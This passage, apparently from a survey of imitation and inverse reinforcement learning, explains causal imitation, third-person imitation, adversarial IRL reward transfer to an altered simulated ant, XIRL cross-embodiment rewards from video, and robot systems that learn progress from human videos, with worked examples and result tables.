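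*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) presents longer tasks with this problem. In one set, a simulated four-legged robot walks through a maze in the wind. The teacher knows which way the robot is facing, but the learner has only a compass that the wind disturbs. The compass helps predict the teacher's turns in the recordings, but when the wind changes, the same reading means something else and the learner turns into walls. In a second set of mazes, a humanoid robot has a vibration sensor that earth tremors disturb.

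The causal version of each method ignores the misleading sensor and uses the robot's other readings from the last few steps. The table shows success rates for cloning and IQ-Learn after the wind or tremors changed. IQ-Learn is an IRL method that learns action values and derives a reward from them.

| Maze | Teacher | Causal IQ-Learn | Ordinary IQ-Learn | Causal cloning | Ordinary cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
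| Four-legged, medium | 87.6% | 84.3% | 0% | 77.9% | 0% |
| Four-legged, large | 55.9% | 58.9% | 0% | 39.8% | 0% |
| Humanoid, medium | 33.8% | 19.1% | 2.4% | 10.4% | 5.4% |
| Humanoid, large | 7.0% | 3.0% | 0% | 8.0% | 5.0% |

The evidence is strong for the four-legged robot, but in the large humanoid maze even the teacher rarely succeeded, and the difference between causal and ordinary cloning is within the margin of error. Before the conditions changed, the ordinary methods did about as well as the causal ones and sometimes seemed better, because the compass helped predict the teacher's actions. Tests under the original conditions would therefore have missed the fault. Tagor and colleagues built the mazes and knew their causal diagrams, so the results show how useful such knowledge is but not how a robot could acquire it.

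### The same task from another camera

A learner may also see everything relevant, but from a different angle than the teacher. Stadie, Abbeel and Sutskever (2017), in *Third-Person Imitation Learning*, build on a method that trains a classifier to tell the teacher's behaviour from the learner's and rewards the learner when the classifier mislabels its behaviour as the teacher's. If the two use different cameras, the classifier can tell them apart by background colour alone, however well the learner behaves.

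Stadie and colleagues therefore train three networks together. A feature extractor turns each image into a list of numbers. A skill classifier uses these numbers to judge whether a run is expert, and a camera classifier uses them to guess which setting the image came from. Both classifiers try to reduce their own errors, L_skill and L_camera, but the extractor minimises

$$L_{\text{skill}} - \lambda L_{\text{camera}}.$$

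It learns features that distinguish skill but not which camera filmed the run, and λ sets how much weight hiding the camera gets. The skill classifier compares two images four steps apart, since a single image may not show whether a run is going well. Its estimated probability that a run is expert is the reward for ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers also supply failed runs from the teacher's setting so the classifier can learn what failure looks like there.

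The experiments covered three simulated tasks, using 50-by-50-pixel images. In the first, a point moved to a target, and the teacher's and learner's cameras differed by about 40 degrees. In the second, a two-joint arm reached for a target, with a similar difference in camera angle and arms of different lengths. In the third, the learner had to balance a pole of a different colour from the teacher's. The method learned reasonable policies for all three tasks, and removing the camera classifier made the results much worse. Its performance was fairly close to that of a learner given demonstrations from its own viewpoint, whereas a policy trained from one viewpoint failed badly when used from the other. For the moving point, performance declined steadily as the angle between the cameras grew.

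Learning failed on the balancing task when the researchers changed the camera angle instead of the colour. With no target in the picture, the features that survived carried too little information. For example, a camera tilted sideways makes an upright pole appear to lean, so the angle of the pole in the image carries information about both the task and the camera. Setting λ too high also destroyed information that the reward needed.

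The same conflict arises whenever something relevant to the task also identifies the camera. If only the teacher's camera ever shows a pedestrian, any feature that represents the pedestrian identifies that camera, and training pushes the extractor to drop it. The same can happen with signs of success. If half of the runs from the teacher's setting succeed and none of the learner's early attempts do, a sign of success shows that the run came from the teacher's setting.

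The survey *Learning from Observation* (2025) divides methods into those that translate the teacher's view into the learner's and those that look for shared features. One method in the second group uses time-aligned recordings of the same demonstration from several viewpoints. This avoids some of the conflict, because two images of the same moment show the pole at the same real angle, even if it looks different in each.

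In *Learn what matters*, Franzmeyer, Torr and Henriques (2022) select the features that matter to the task before comparing teacher and learner. They mix real steps from the demonstrations with false ones, made by pairing two recorded states at random, and keep the features that best distinguish the two. In a block-pushing task, this kept the blocks' positions and dropped the agent's. But it would also drop a vase that the teacher walked around, because an object that never moves looks the same in real and false steps.

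A learner can also combine the views instead of making them alike. *Active Third-Person Imitation Learning* (Klein and Singla, 2023) studies a learner that chooses where to watch from when each viewpoint shows only part of the teacher's behaviour. At the crossing, a second camera on the far side of the van would show the learner the pedestrian, provided that the learner kept the information only that camera captured.

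## The ant with disabled legs: does a learned reward survive a change of body?

A learner that sees everything the teacher sees may still be unable to move like the teacher. IRL should have its clearest advantage over copying in this case, because a reward, unlike a policy, specifies what the movement should achieve and leaves open which joints to move. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) tested this in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, using a simulated four-legged robot called the ant. They estimated a reward from an ant that could run forwards, then disabled and shrank two of its front legs and used the reward to train a new policy for the altered body.

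The teacher was a policy that Fu and colleagues had trained on the true reward, which they hid from the learner. The healthy ant moves sideways. With two legs disabled, it has to turn to face its direction of travel and crawl with its hind legs, so the old joint movements are useless.

### A classifier with a reward inside

The method, adversarial IRL (AIRL), trains the learner's policy against a discriminator, a classifier that judges whether a step came from the teacher or the learner. A step consists of a state s, an action a and the next state s′. Training repeats four operations:

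1. Run the learner's current policy in the teacher's environment and record its steps.
2. Train the discriminator to tell these steps from the teacher's.
3. Convert the discriminator's output into a reward that is higher for steps that look like the teacher's.
4. Improve the policy by reinforcement learning with this reward.

Stadie and colleagues built their third-person method on a similar loop, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). GAIL's discriminator can take any form, and once the learner matches the teacher it outputs one half for every step. That leaves nothing to reuse as a reward. Fu and colleagues therefore build the reward into the discriminator, whose estimate of the probability that a step came from the teacher is

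$$D(s,a,s') = \frac{e^{f(s,s')}}{e^{f(s,s')} + \pi(a \mid s)}, \qquad f(s,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

Here π is the learner's current policy, g is the reward term, and h is a shaping term. After training, the researchers keep g and discard h. The reward in the third operation is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π(a | s). The learner therefore maximises f plus a bonus for varied behaviour, as in maximum causal entropy IRL.

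If training succeeds, the learner's policy equals the teacher's and D is one half, so f equals log π. An unrestricted f would reward the learner for acting as the teacher did. The lever problem shows how the restricted form avoids this. With a discount factor of 0.5, f must be −0.31 for pushing left (to room x), −1.31 for pushing right (to room y) and 0 in both rooms.

Both pushes start in the hallway, so g(s) and h(s) are the same for both. The difference of 1 between them has to come from the rooms they lead to:

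$$0.5\,[h(x) - h(y)] = 1, \quad\text{so}\quad h(x) - h(y) = 2.$$

In room x the next state is x again, so g(x) + 0.5h(x) − h(x) = 0 and g(x) is half of h(x). The same holds for y, so g(x) − g(y) = 1, the true difference between the rooms. The misleading alternative, a reward for pushing left, cannot arise because g depends only on the room and not on the push. A learner with the reversed lever will push right and reach room x.

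### When the reward term is the true reward

Fu and colleagues prove that, under several assumptions, g equals the true reward plus a constant and h equals the teacher's value function plus a constant. The true reward and g must both depend only on the state. Taking a given action in a given state must always lead to the same next state, and training must reach its optimum. The dynamics must also link all the states. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such links connects them.

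A chessboard shows why the links matter. Suppose a teacher has to move one square up, down, left or right on every turn. She alternates between white and black squares, so a bonus for white squares would pay out every second turn whatever she did, and her behaviour cannot reveal whether she receives one. A learner that is able to stand still could then settle on a white square to collect a bonus that does not exist. If the teacher could also stand still, she could reach both colours from any square, and her choices would show whether she preferred white. (The lever's hallway is not linked to the rooms either, which is why g(s) remains undetermined there.)

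When actions have uncertain outcomes, f is only a single-sample estimate of its correct value. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the separation into reward and shaping is then approximate, as it also is if g can depend on actions.

Fu and colleagues also claim the converse, that a reward that works under all dynamics must depend only on the state. As stated, this is too strong. Their counterexample covers rewards that depend on actions, but a reward for moving from one state to the next can include potential shaping and still lead to the right policy in any body.

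### Scores on the ant and in the maze

A second experiment changed the surroundings instead of the body. A point had to reach a goal in a small maze where a wall forced it to go around on the left. For the test, the researchers moved the wall so that the point had to go around on the right. The table gives mean scores over five runs, and higher is better.

| Method | Maze | Ant with disabled legs |
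|---|---|---|
| Training on the true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| AIRL, reward for states only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL, reward for states and actions | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAIL's policy, transferred directly | −29.9 | −58.8 |

In the maze, the state-only reward was almost as good as the true one, while the state-action reward favoured the old path, which the wall now blocked. On the ant, only the state-only reward produced any forward movement, although its score was 41% of the true reward's. Since the two versions of AIRL differed only in what the reward could depend on, this is good evidence that restricting it to states matters. The restriction is not sufficient by itself, because an older adversarial method that evaluated whole trajectories scored below −40 on both tasks with or without it.

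The test favoured AIRL in two ways. The injured ant's state has the same format as the healthy one's, so the reward could be applied to it without solving a correspondence problem. The reward term was also a linear function of the state, which can reward forward speed but can hardly describe a gait. This may have helped the reward transfer.

A reused reward also has to guide a learner that can't yet do anything. During training, the discriminator compares the teacher with an increasingly skilled learner, so it can stop scoring early, clumsy behaviour as bad. Fu and colleagues reduced this problem by including the learner's steps from the previous 20 rounds in the discriminator's training data.

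Later researchers got mixed results from the same or similar tests. In *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), state-only AIRL scored 176 on the injured ant and the state-action version scored 46, so even the unrestricted reward was of some use. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a variant that learned to run like the healthy ant but failed to relearn with disabled legs, and suggests that the leg sizes Fu and colleagues chose may have made relearning easier. In *State Alignment-based Imitation Learning* (2019), AIRL scored −3,253 on an ant whose front legs were only a quarter shorter, while the paper's own method scored 3,306.

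Researchers proposing a rival method have little reason to tune AIRL carefully, so these numbers are weak evidence about the best it can do. They do suggest it is difficult to use. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022) leaves AIRL out of a table of results because its training was unstable. According to *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the choice of reinforcement learning algorithm affects whether the learned reward term is free of shaping. The adversarial approach has better support in statistical theory. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2023 result that, with enough data, training against a logistic discriminator is equivalent to an established econometric method with the best possible weights. But using the data efficiently doesn't help when the data are ambiguous, for example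 about whether the teacher cares about her actions.

### When the teacher cares about effort

Effort depends on what an agent does as well as where it ends up. Suppose the teacher at the lever likes both rooms equally but finds pushing left 1 unit easier, so she pushes left 73% of the time. A state-only learner can explain this only by concluding that room x is better. When the lever is reversed, it therefore pushes right, the harder direction, to reach a room the teacher did not prefer.

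Whether the learner should take on the teacher's dislike of pushing right is debatable, since a movement that is awkward for her may be easy for a robot. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020) use state-only rewards in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* because how good an action is depends on the dynamics. But if the learner's movements wear out its motors or endanger people nearby, someone has to add penalties for this to the reward.

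Restricting the reward to states can lower performance even if the body stays the same. Fu and colleagues tested imitation without transfer. On the half-cheetah, a simulated runner, state-only AIRL scored 892, compared with 1,840 for the unrestricted version and 1,811 for the teacher. The difference was smaller on the healthy ant, where state-only AIRL scored 1,089 and the unrestricted version scored 1,239.

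### A learner that never has the teacher's body

AIRL's learner practises in the healthy ant's body while it estimates the reward, and loses the use of two legs only afterwards. A robot that watches a person cannot practise in a human body. Viano and colleagues study a learner that has only its own body and does not know the teacher's dynamics. The learner runs maximum causal entropy IRL as if the teacher had the same body, to find a policy that visits each state as often as the teacher did.

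They compare this learner with one whose teacher demonstrated in the learner's body. To measure how far the two bodies differ, they take each state and action, add up the absolute differences in the probabilities of the next states, and call the largest total d. If no state's true reward is further from zero than R_max, the loss in value is at most

$$\frac{\gamma\, R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; d.$$

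Their example is close to the lever problem. Suppose room x is worth 1 per step and room y is worth −1, with a discount factor of 0.5. The teacher always pushes left, but her lever slips 10% of the time and sends her to y. The learner's lever never slips. To match her visits, the learner pushes right 10% of the time, so it earns 0.8 instead of 1. In this case d is 0.2, and the bound on the loss is 0.4.

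The bound is much less informative for long tasks. With a discount factor of 0.99, if an action's outcome changes just 1% of the time, the bound equals the largest loss any policy could suffer. It therefore gives no useful guarantee for a body that has lost two legs.

To reduce the loss, Viano and colleagues train the learner against an opponent that takes control with a fixed probability and makes the worst available move. In the lever example, an opponent that takes control 10% of the time pushes right whenever it can. Those pushes account for all the visits to room y, so the learner doesn't need to go there itself. It pushes left every time, which eliminates the loss.

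This works perfectly only because the opponent interferes exactly as often as the teacher's lever slips. Interfering too rarely leaves some of the loss, and interfering too often makes the learner overcautious. Choosing the right rate requires at least a rough estimate of the teacher's dynamics. In tests on small grids, up to 20% of the teacher's moves had random outcomes. Ordinary IRL performed worse as the mismatch grew, while the robust version stayed closer to a learner with the true reward. The robust version sometimes did slightly worse when the teacher's moves were reliable. Viano and colleagues reported its results for the best of several rates, which they could identify because they knew the true reward.

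Sometimes a learner cannot match the teacher's visits. If the teacher's lever always works but the learner's slips 10% of the time, the teacher reaches room x on every run and the learner on at most 90%. Viano and colleagues test for such cases by checking whether a set of linear equations for the learner's action probabilities has a solution. However, the test doesn't require those probabilities to lie between 0 and 1, so the equations here have a solution in which the learner pushes left with a "probability" of 1.11.

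A learner that maximises a reward does not need an exact match. It can push left even if it sometimes slips, or crawl when it cannot run. But this depends on the reward being right in states the teacher may never have visited.

### How different the teachers must be

Observing the task under several dynamics can replace the assumption that the reward depends only on the state, but Cao and colleagues' proof for two teachers assumes that the learner knows both policies exactly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows how this approach can fail when the learner has only a finite number of demonstrations.

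In their example, two teachers move between states 0 and 1, and both want to be in state 1. The first teacher's actions have no effect on where she goes, and the second's have a tiny effect, only in state 0. Both choose almost at random, since their choices hardly matter. Together they satisfy the condition for identifying the reward, but the exact opposite of the true reward fits their behaviour almost as well. A learner that adopts this opposite reward in a body whose actions work properly will avoid state 1.

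Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore measure how different the teachers' dynamics are. Under any one set of dynamics, certain changes to the reward have no effect on behaviour, and these changes form a flat surface in the space of all rewards. Adding a constant is undetectable under any dynamics, so two such surfaces always have one direction in common. The angle between them in the next most similar direction, θ₂, shows how well the second teacher can reveal what the first leaves open. If both teachers are within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward, then a learner with any dynamics loses at most

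$$\frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta_2/2)},$$

where η and σ are constants that depend on the problem. Reducing the angle from 90 to 10 degrees makes the permitted loss 66 times as large.

Two teachers are therefore enough if they differ sufficiently, and with more than two, the result uses the most different pair. The constants in the bound can be enormous, though. With the usual entropy bonus at a weight of 1, two actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards of up to 1, just two of the factors multiply to about two trillion. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour emphasise that these are worst-case guarantees and may be improvable.

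With a single teacher and no restriction on the reward, they can guarantee approximate transfer only to similar dynamics. The injured ant's dynamics differ far too much from the original ant's for that guarantee to apply. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, the assumption that the reward depends only on the state supplied the information that would otherwise have had to come from a second teacher.

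Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested their result on a grid where wind sometimes pushed one teacher north and the other east. They gave the learner between 1,000 and 1,000,000 demonstrations from each teacher. The learner then had to act either in a south wind or in no wind with its action commands shifted, so that each one moved it in a different direction. With stronger winds, the teachers' dynamics differed more, and the learned reward transferred better in both tests.

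Villin and colleagues, whose learner chooses the dynamics in which it watches the teacher, also allow the reward to depend on actions. The learner tries all available dynamics in turn before it starts choosing, because its early estimates are too poor to show which would be most informative. They prove that after this first phase, its loss across the available dynamics is roughly inversely proportional to the number of rounds, however many dynamics there are. They suggest that a robotics lab could vary the weight or friction of the objects a person handles, which takes few resources compared with collecting demonstrations. This would change the task's physics, but the person would still perform every demonstration with human hands.

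## Sticks and a gripper sweeping debris: a reward learned across bodies from video

A lab could record several teachers with different bodies and look for what their recordings have in common, instead of changing the objects that a person handles. *XIRL* (Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) did this in a simple simulated world where three sticks and a gripper swept up debris. The method, cross-embodiment inverse reinforcement learning, learns a reward from video without data on the teachers' actions. This reward needs only a picture, so it can score a learner whose body appears in none of the videos, whereas the reward for the injured ant needed a state in the same format.

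### One task, four bodies

The simulated world is flat and viewed from above. Three blocks of debris lie in a row, and the agent starts below them and has to push all three into a pink zone at the top. The three sticks differ only in length. They can move forwards or backwards and turn. The gripper is a disc with two fingers, which it can also open and close.

The long stick can sweep up all three blocks at once, while the short stick and the gripper often have to move one block at a time. Demonstrations average 48 steps with the long stick, 59.9 with the medium stick, 81.7 with the short stick and 110.8 with the gripper. At eight steps per second, these averages range from 6 to almost 14 seconds.

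Zakka and colleagues trained the teacher policies on the true reward, the fraction of the blocks inside the zone. They then ran these policies, keeping only the successes, until they had 1,000 demonstrations for each body. The learner received only the videos, with no record of the actions.

Matching these videos by time would pair the wrong moments. Halfway through their videos, the long stick may have moved all three blocks halfway to the zone, while the gripper has delivered one and is going back for another.

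### Sending a frame there and back

XIRL matches the videos by temporal cycle-consistency, a training method from 2019 that one of its researchers, Debidatta Dwibedi, had helped to develop. Someone must collect videos of the same task, but nobody has to mark which frames correspond. Training repeats four steps:

1. Take two videos and pass every frame through an encoder, a neural network that turns an image into a list of 32 numbers called its embedding.
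2. Pick a frame t from the first video and find its soft nearest neighbour in the second. This is an average of the second video's embeddings in which closer ones count for more.
3. Cycle back by comparing this average with every frame of the first video, which gives an expected frame number μ.
4. Adjust the encoder to reduce the squared difference between μ and t.

Let u_k be the embedding of frame k in the first video and v_k the embedding of frame k in the second. Steps 2 and 3 are then

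$$\tilde v = \sum_k \alpha_k v_k, \quad \alpha_k = \frac{e^{-\lVert u_t - v_k\rVert^2}}{\sum_j e^{-\lVert u_t - v_j\rVert^2}}, \qquad \mu = \sum_k \beta_k\, k, \quad \beta_k = \frac{e^{-\lVert \tilde v - u_k\rVert^2}}{\sum_j e^{-\lVert \tilde v - u_j\rVert^2}}.$$

Suppose there are only two blocks and each embedding is a single number. The long stick's video has three frames, showing the start, the halfway point and both blocks delivered. The gripper's video has five, because the gripper makes two trips. One encoder tracks how far the task has advanced, and another tracks how close the agent is to the zone. Both give the long stick's frames the values 0, 3 and 6, and they differ only on the gripper's video.

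| Gripper's frame | Progress encoder | Cycles back to | Position encoder | Cycles back to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: start | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 1: first block delivered | 1.5 | 1.0 | 6 | 2.5 |
| 2: back at the second block | 3 | 2.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 3: halfway with the second block | 4.5 | 3.0 | 3 | 3.0 |
| 4: both blocks delivered | 6 | 3.9 | 6 | 2.5 |

The progress encoder gives the gripper's frame 1 a value of 1.5, equally far from the long stick's first two frames. Its soft nearest neighbour is therefore also 1.5, and the closest gripper frame to that is frame 1 again. The position encoder gives frame 1 a value of 6, which matches the long stick's last frame. Gripper frames 1 and 4 match that frame equally well, so the expected frame number is 2.5 and the penalty is (2.5 − 1)², or 2.25. Averaged over the five frames, the penalty is about 0.004 for the progress encoder and 1.3 for the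 position encoder. Training therefore favours embeddings that follow the task rather than the agent.

However, a low penalty does not guarantee a sensible match. If an encoder gave the gripper's frames the values 6, 4.5, 3, 1.5 and 0, it would match the start of one video with the end of the other, yet every frame would still cycle back almost exactly to itself. Training probably avoids this because one encoder processes both videos, and blocks inside the zone look much the same whichever body pushed them there.

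### Distance to the goal as a reward

After training, Zakka and colleagues freeze the encoder φ and average the embeddings of the last frames of all the demonstrations. This average, g, represents the finished task. The reward for a state s, seen as an image, is

$$r(s) = -\frac{1}{\kappa}\,\lVert \phi(s) - g \rVert^2,$$

where κ keeps the numbers in a convenient range. The researchers set it to the average distance between a demonstration's first frame and the goal.

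In the example, g and κ are both 6. The rewards are −6, −1.5 and 0 for the long stick's three frames, and −6, −3.4, −1.5, −0.4 and 0 for the gripper's five. The reward rises even while the gripper goes back for the second block, when no block is moving.

The encoder estimates how far the task has advanced in each image, and the reward depends only on how close that is to the finished task. This doesn't require matching poses between bodies, and the learner doesn't have to keep pace with a reference recording. An engineer can therefore use the same reward to train a new body with ordinary reinforcement learning.

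### Sweeping with an unfamiliar body

Zakka and colleagues first tested learners whose own bodies appeared in the videos. They then held out one body at a time, trained the encoder on the other three, and used the resulting reward to train the fourth. They compared XIRL with several other learned rewards:

- a standard image-recognition network without further training (in the first test only)
- a classifier that distinguishes final frames from all others
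- LIFS, which pairs frames of different bodies by time
- a time-contrastive network, which learns to place neighbouring frames of a video close together and more distant ones further apart

In both tests, learners improved with less practice under XIRL's reward than under the alternatives. They needed no more practice than learners with the true reward, and sometimes less. The true reward changes only when a block enters or leaves the zone, so it provides little guidance early in training. Zakka and colleagues show these results as learning curves averaged over five training runs, without a table of final scores.

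The four held-out tests varied in difficulty. The medium stick falls between the short and long sticks that the encoder had trained on. The gripper is a better test because the encoder had trained only on sticks. The camera, zone and blocks looked the same in every case. The learner's policy also received the exact positions of its body and the blocks, and images were used only to compute the reward. The experiment therefore tested whether the reward transfers, but not whether the learner could act from images.

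Another test used real videos of people pushing an object, from an earlier study by Schmeckpeper and colleagues. The learner was a simulated Sawyer, an industrial robot arm. The earlier study's method, RLV, needed a person to label pairs of matching human and robot frames. XIRL used no such labels, yet the arm learned with less practice than it did with RLV or the task's own reward for success. Zakka and colleagues copied RLV's results from the earlier paper, which used a different implementation of the same learning algorithm, and this may explain part of the difference.

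They also filmed 93 demonstrations of someone moving five pens into one cup and then another, using bare hands, tweezers, kitchen tongs, ski gloves and a lobster costume. Average times ranged from 10.8 seconds with a whole hand to 38.1 seconds with a clamp. When someone left the pens in the first cup, the learned reward reached about half the level of a completed run. The researchers plotted this reward but did not train a robot with it, and they trained no policy on a real robot in any of their experiments.

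### When some demonstrations fail

XIRL assumes that every video ends in success and that all the videos go through the same stages in the same order. The second assumption is easy to satisfy in the sweeping task because the true reward treats all blocks alike. Videos of people setting a table might not satisfy it, because if one person lays the fork first and another lays the knife first, the half-set table in one video has no matching frame in the other.

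Mattson, Aribandi and Brown (2024), in *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations*, tested the first assumption on the same sweeping task. They added random actions to competent policies, which produced runs that delivered from none to all three of the blocks. They trained each method on 200 runs for each of three bodies and tested the reward on the medium stick.

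With only successful runs, XIRL's learner reliably delivered all three blocks and did better than a learner with the true reward. With a mix of successful and failed runs, it could not get a single block close to the zone. Mattson and colleagues had computed the goal embedding from images of real successes, so the problem did not come from averaging in the last frames of failed runs. It came from the matching. Cycle-consistency tends to match the end of a failed run with the end of a successful one, which gives them similar embeddings. In one failed run, the learned reward rose sharply although the agent had not completed the task.

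Mattson and colleagues tried several repairs based on human judgements, which they simulated from the true reward:

- **X-RLHF** dropped cycle-consistency and learned a reward directly from 5,000 comparisons between pairs of runs. It assumes that the judge is Boltzmann-rational.
- **XIRL-Buckets** sorted the runs into 18 groups by quality and applied cycle-consistency only within each group.
- **XTriplets** learned an embedding from ranked sets of three runs.

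X-RLHF and XIRL-Buckets restored much of the lost performance, with X-RLHF slightly ahead, but neither matched XIRL trained on successful runs. XTriplets did poorly although it used far more judgements. XIRL-Buckets needed only about 600 ratings, one per run, so it is more practical if a real person has to supply them. X-RLHF's learner pushed as many blocks as it could in one go, and its reward gave it little incentive to return for the rest.

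| Reward | Pairs of runs ranked correctly | Learner's performance |
|---|---|---|
| X-RLHF, mixed runs | 85% | Fairly good |
| XIRL, successful runs | 84% | Best |
| Goal classifier, mixed runs | 76% | Poor |
| XIRL, mixed runs | 75% | Worst |
| XIRL-Buckets, mixed runs | 71% | Fairly good |
| XTriplets, mixed runs | 67% | Poor |

XIRL-Buckets ranked runs less accurately than XIRL did on the same mixed data, but it trained a far better learner. Ranking finished runs tests the total reward of each run, while a learner chooses actions from moment to moment. So a learner can still choose badly in the few states that matter most, even when its reward ranks most runs correctly.

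### Completion without care

XIRL is called IRL, but its training uses no behavioural model or choice set to explain why the teacher acted as she did. It can therefore still learn the right goal from a teacher who is slow, misjudges the physics or takes an odd route, provided that she finishes and passes through the usual stages. But the same omission means that XIRL learns to recognise when a task is complete, which may be only part of what the teacher wanted.

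Suppose several people clear a table, and some carry five plates at a time. One man carries one at a time because his hands are small. A woman who could carry five also carries one at a time, because the plates are antiques. In ordinary IRL, her choice is evidence that she cares about the plates, since she could have cleared them faster. XIRL matches both videos with those of the people who carry five, and treats the extra trips as another way of reaching the same goal. The resulting reward would give a robot no reason to avoid stacking the plates.

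The learner would also have a reason to finish quickly, because every step before completion adds a negative reward. In the example with two blocks, the long stick collects a total of −7.5 and the gripper −11.3, although both finish the task. The formula creates this preference for speed, which no teacher showed.

The sweeping benchmark could not reveal such omissions because its teachers had learned from a reward for completion alone. One of Zakka and colleagues' plots hints at the problem. A robot arm collides with a drawer instead of opening it, and the learned reward gives it partial credit for moving in the right direction. That credit may help an untrained policy find the drawer, but the encoder was trained only on successes. It never learned that a collision is bad, and its output for a damaged drawer is an extrapolation. As with the ant's state-only reward, someone who cares about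 effort or damage has to add a penalty.

### Using progress to correct a robot's mistakes

*Robot Self-Improvement via Human-Video Dynamics Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to real robots. It describes a value model that learns from human videos how close a scene is to success, whichever body is acting. A later version of the paper, *Learning from Failure* (2026), gives the details.

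This model does not match videos with each other. During its initial training, the target for a frame at time t, in a video that ends at time T, is

$$V_t = \gamma^{\,T-t}\, r_T,$$

where r_T is 1 for success and −1 for failure. Progress therefore means closeness in time to the end, which brings back the problem of speed. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first frame of a 48-step demonstration would get a target of 0.62, and the first frame of a 111-step demonstration would get 0.33, even if the two scenes looked alike. A model that cannot tell which to expect will predict something in between. On the other hand, failures have their own label here, so the end of a failed run does not count as success.

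Chen, Zhang and colleagues train three models on about a million samples of human video. One proposes actions, one predicts their results, and the third is the value model. An engineer supplies part of the correspondence by describing every action, human or robot, by the wrist's position and orientation and a single number for how far the hand is closed. The researchers then adapt the prediction and value models using about 400 attempts by the robot, which also provide examples of failure that human videos rarely show.

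When the robot fails at a task, the system goes back through the recording. For a given moment, it looks for a successful run that reached a similar value in a similar-looking scene. It uses that run to generate alternative actions and predicts the result of each. The action with the highest predicted value becomes a training example for the robot's policy.

The researchers tested this on seven household tasks, including putting socks in a drawer and taking a drink out of a microwave. Five used a mobile robot and two used a fixed arm. After training on 25 remote-controlled demonstrations per task, the average success rate was 40%. After two rounds of 20 attempts and corrections, it was 81%.

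The best evidence for the value model is a test in which the researchers returned the robot to 30 failed states and tried differently ranked actions from each. The top-ranked action led to recovery in 19 cases, the middle-ranked in 10 and the lowest-ranked in one. Human video also seems to help. On the five mobile-robot tasks, the final success rate was 85% with all the video, 60% with half of it and 52% with none. The researchers removed the video from all three models, so the comparison does not show how much the value model contributed.

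According to the project page, the robot improves without human intervention. People gave no corrections during these rounds, but they did label each attempt as a success or failure and reset the scene afterward.

The value model can also fail to detect that a task has become impossible, and rate the scene as closer to success than it is. In 8 of 37 failed attempts the researchers examined, the scene had changed in a way the robot could not undo. The system's checks rejected most of the proposed corrections in these cases, but 18% of the frames still entered the training data. They made up about 7% of all corrections, so the damage was probably small.

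### Progress as a place in the video

In *HOST*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) use progress without any reward. They show a robot one video of a person doing a new task, and the robot uses progress to keep its place in the video while it works.

To train the system, the researchers match videos with robot recordings of the same task. They combine cycle-consistency with dynamic time warping, which finds the match with the smallest total difference between two sequences while moving only forwards through both. This favours matches that keep events in order over the reversed matches that cycle-consistency alone would allow. It also relies more heavily on the assumption that teacher and learner do things in the same order.

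The researchers checked the matches against events that people had marked. Matching by clock time was off by an average of 7.9% of the task, while matching by progress was off by 0.6%. In a 30-second video, those errors would be about 2.4 seconds and 0.2 seconds.

HOST then learns to estimate the robot's progress through the video, predict what the robot's own cameras should see as the task advances, and then work out actions that would produce those images. During training, it learns to predict the moments in the robot's recording that match the next part of the video, rather than moments a fixed time ahead. The researchers measured what each use of progress contributed.

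| How the system uses the video | Success on new tasks |
|---|---|
| Receives the whole video | 21% |
| Receives the part chosen by clock time | 29% |
| Receives the part chosen by progress | 45% |
| Also predicts the robot's matching future | 62% |

The tests used a two-armed robot and 50 new tasks. In the main comparison, HOST succeeded 62% of the time, 43 percentage points more than the best other method given the same video. The best system retrained on 50 robot demonstrations per task reached 56%. Retraining took at least four hours per task, while HOST needed an average of 29 seconds, roughly the time it takes to record the video. When someone moved an object while the robot was working, success fell by only 9 points, which suggests that the robot can work out where it is in the task after an interruption.

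The 29 seconds do not include the system's original training, which used 193,462 robot recordings of 229 tasks and 5,847 human videos, each paired with robot recordings of the same task. HOST performed poorly when trained on the human–robot pairs alone. The robot therefore learns from the single video which task to do and in what order, but the system learned from the earlier pairs how human movements relate to those of its own arms. Chen, Wang and colleagues tested HOST on only this type of robot, so they do not know whether it would work with a very different body.

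XIRL and HOST use similar matches in opposite ways. In Nehaniv and Dautenhahn's terms, XIRL's reward promotes goal emulation, since a learner may reach the goal in any way it can. HOST follows the video stage by stage, which is closer to imitation. If the teacher carries antique plates one at a time, HOST is more likely to do the same, though it does not estimate why she does it. Like the robot hand that copied filmed movements, it also has no information about how hard the teacher grips or presses, a limit that Chen, Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

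## Robots trained on human video: does scale supply the mapping?

HOST learned from human videos paired with robot recordings of the same task, and such pairs are expensive to collect. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) used no such pairs. It treated a person as one more kind of robot, alongside the many that a large model had already learned to control. The paper reports that the model could learn from human video once it had trained on sufficiently varied robot data. If this holds generally, scale might supply the human-to-robot correspondence that engineers otherwise have to build.

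Most of the team worked at Physical Intelligence, the robotics company that develops the model, and the others were at Georgia Tech.

### A person as another kind of robot

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs robot movements. Developers usually start with a model trained on images and text from the web, then train it by behaviour cloning on recordings of people operating robots by remote control. Kareer and colleagues used a VLA called π0.5, which first generates a short subtask in words, such as "pick up the spice bottle", and then generates the movements for it.

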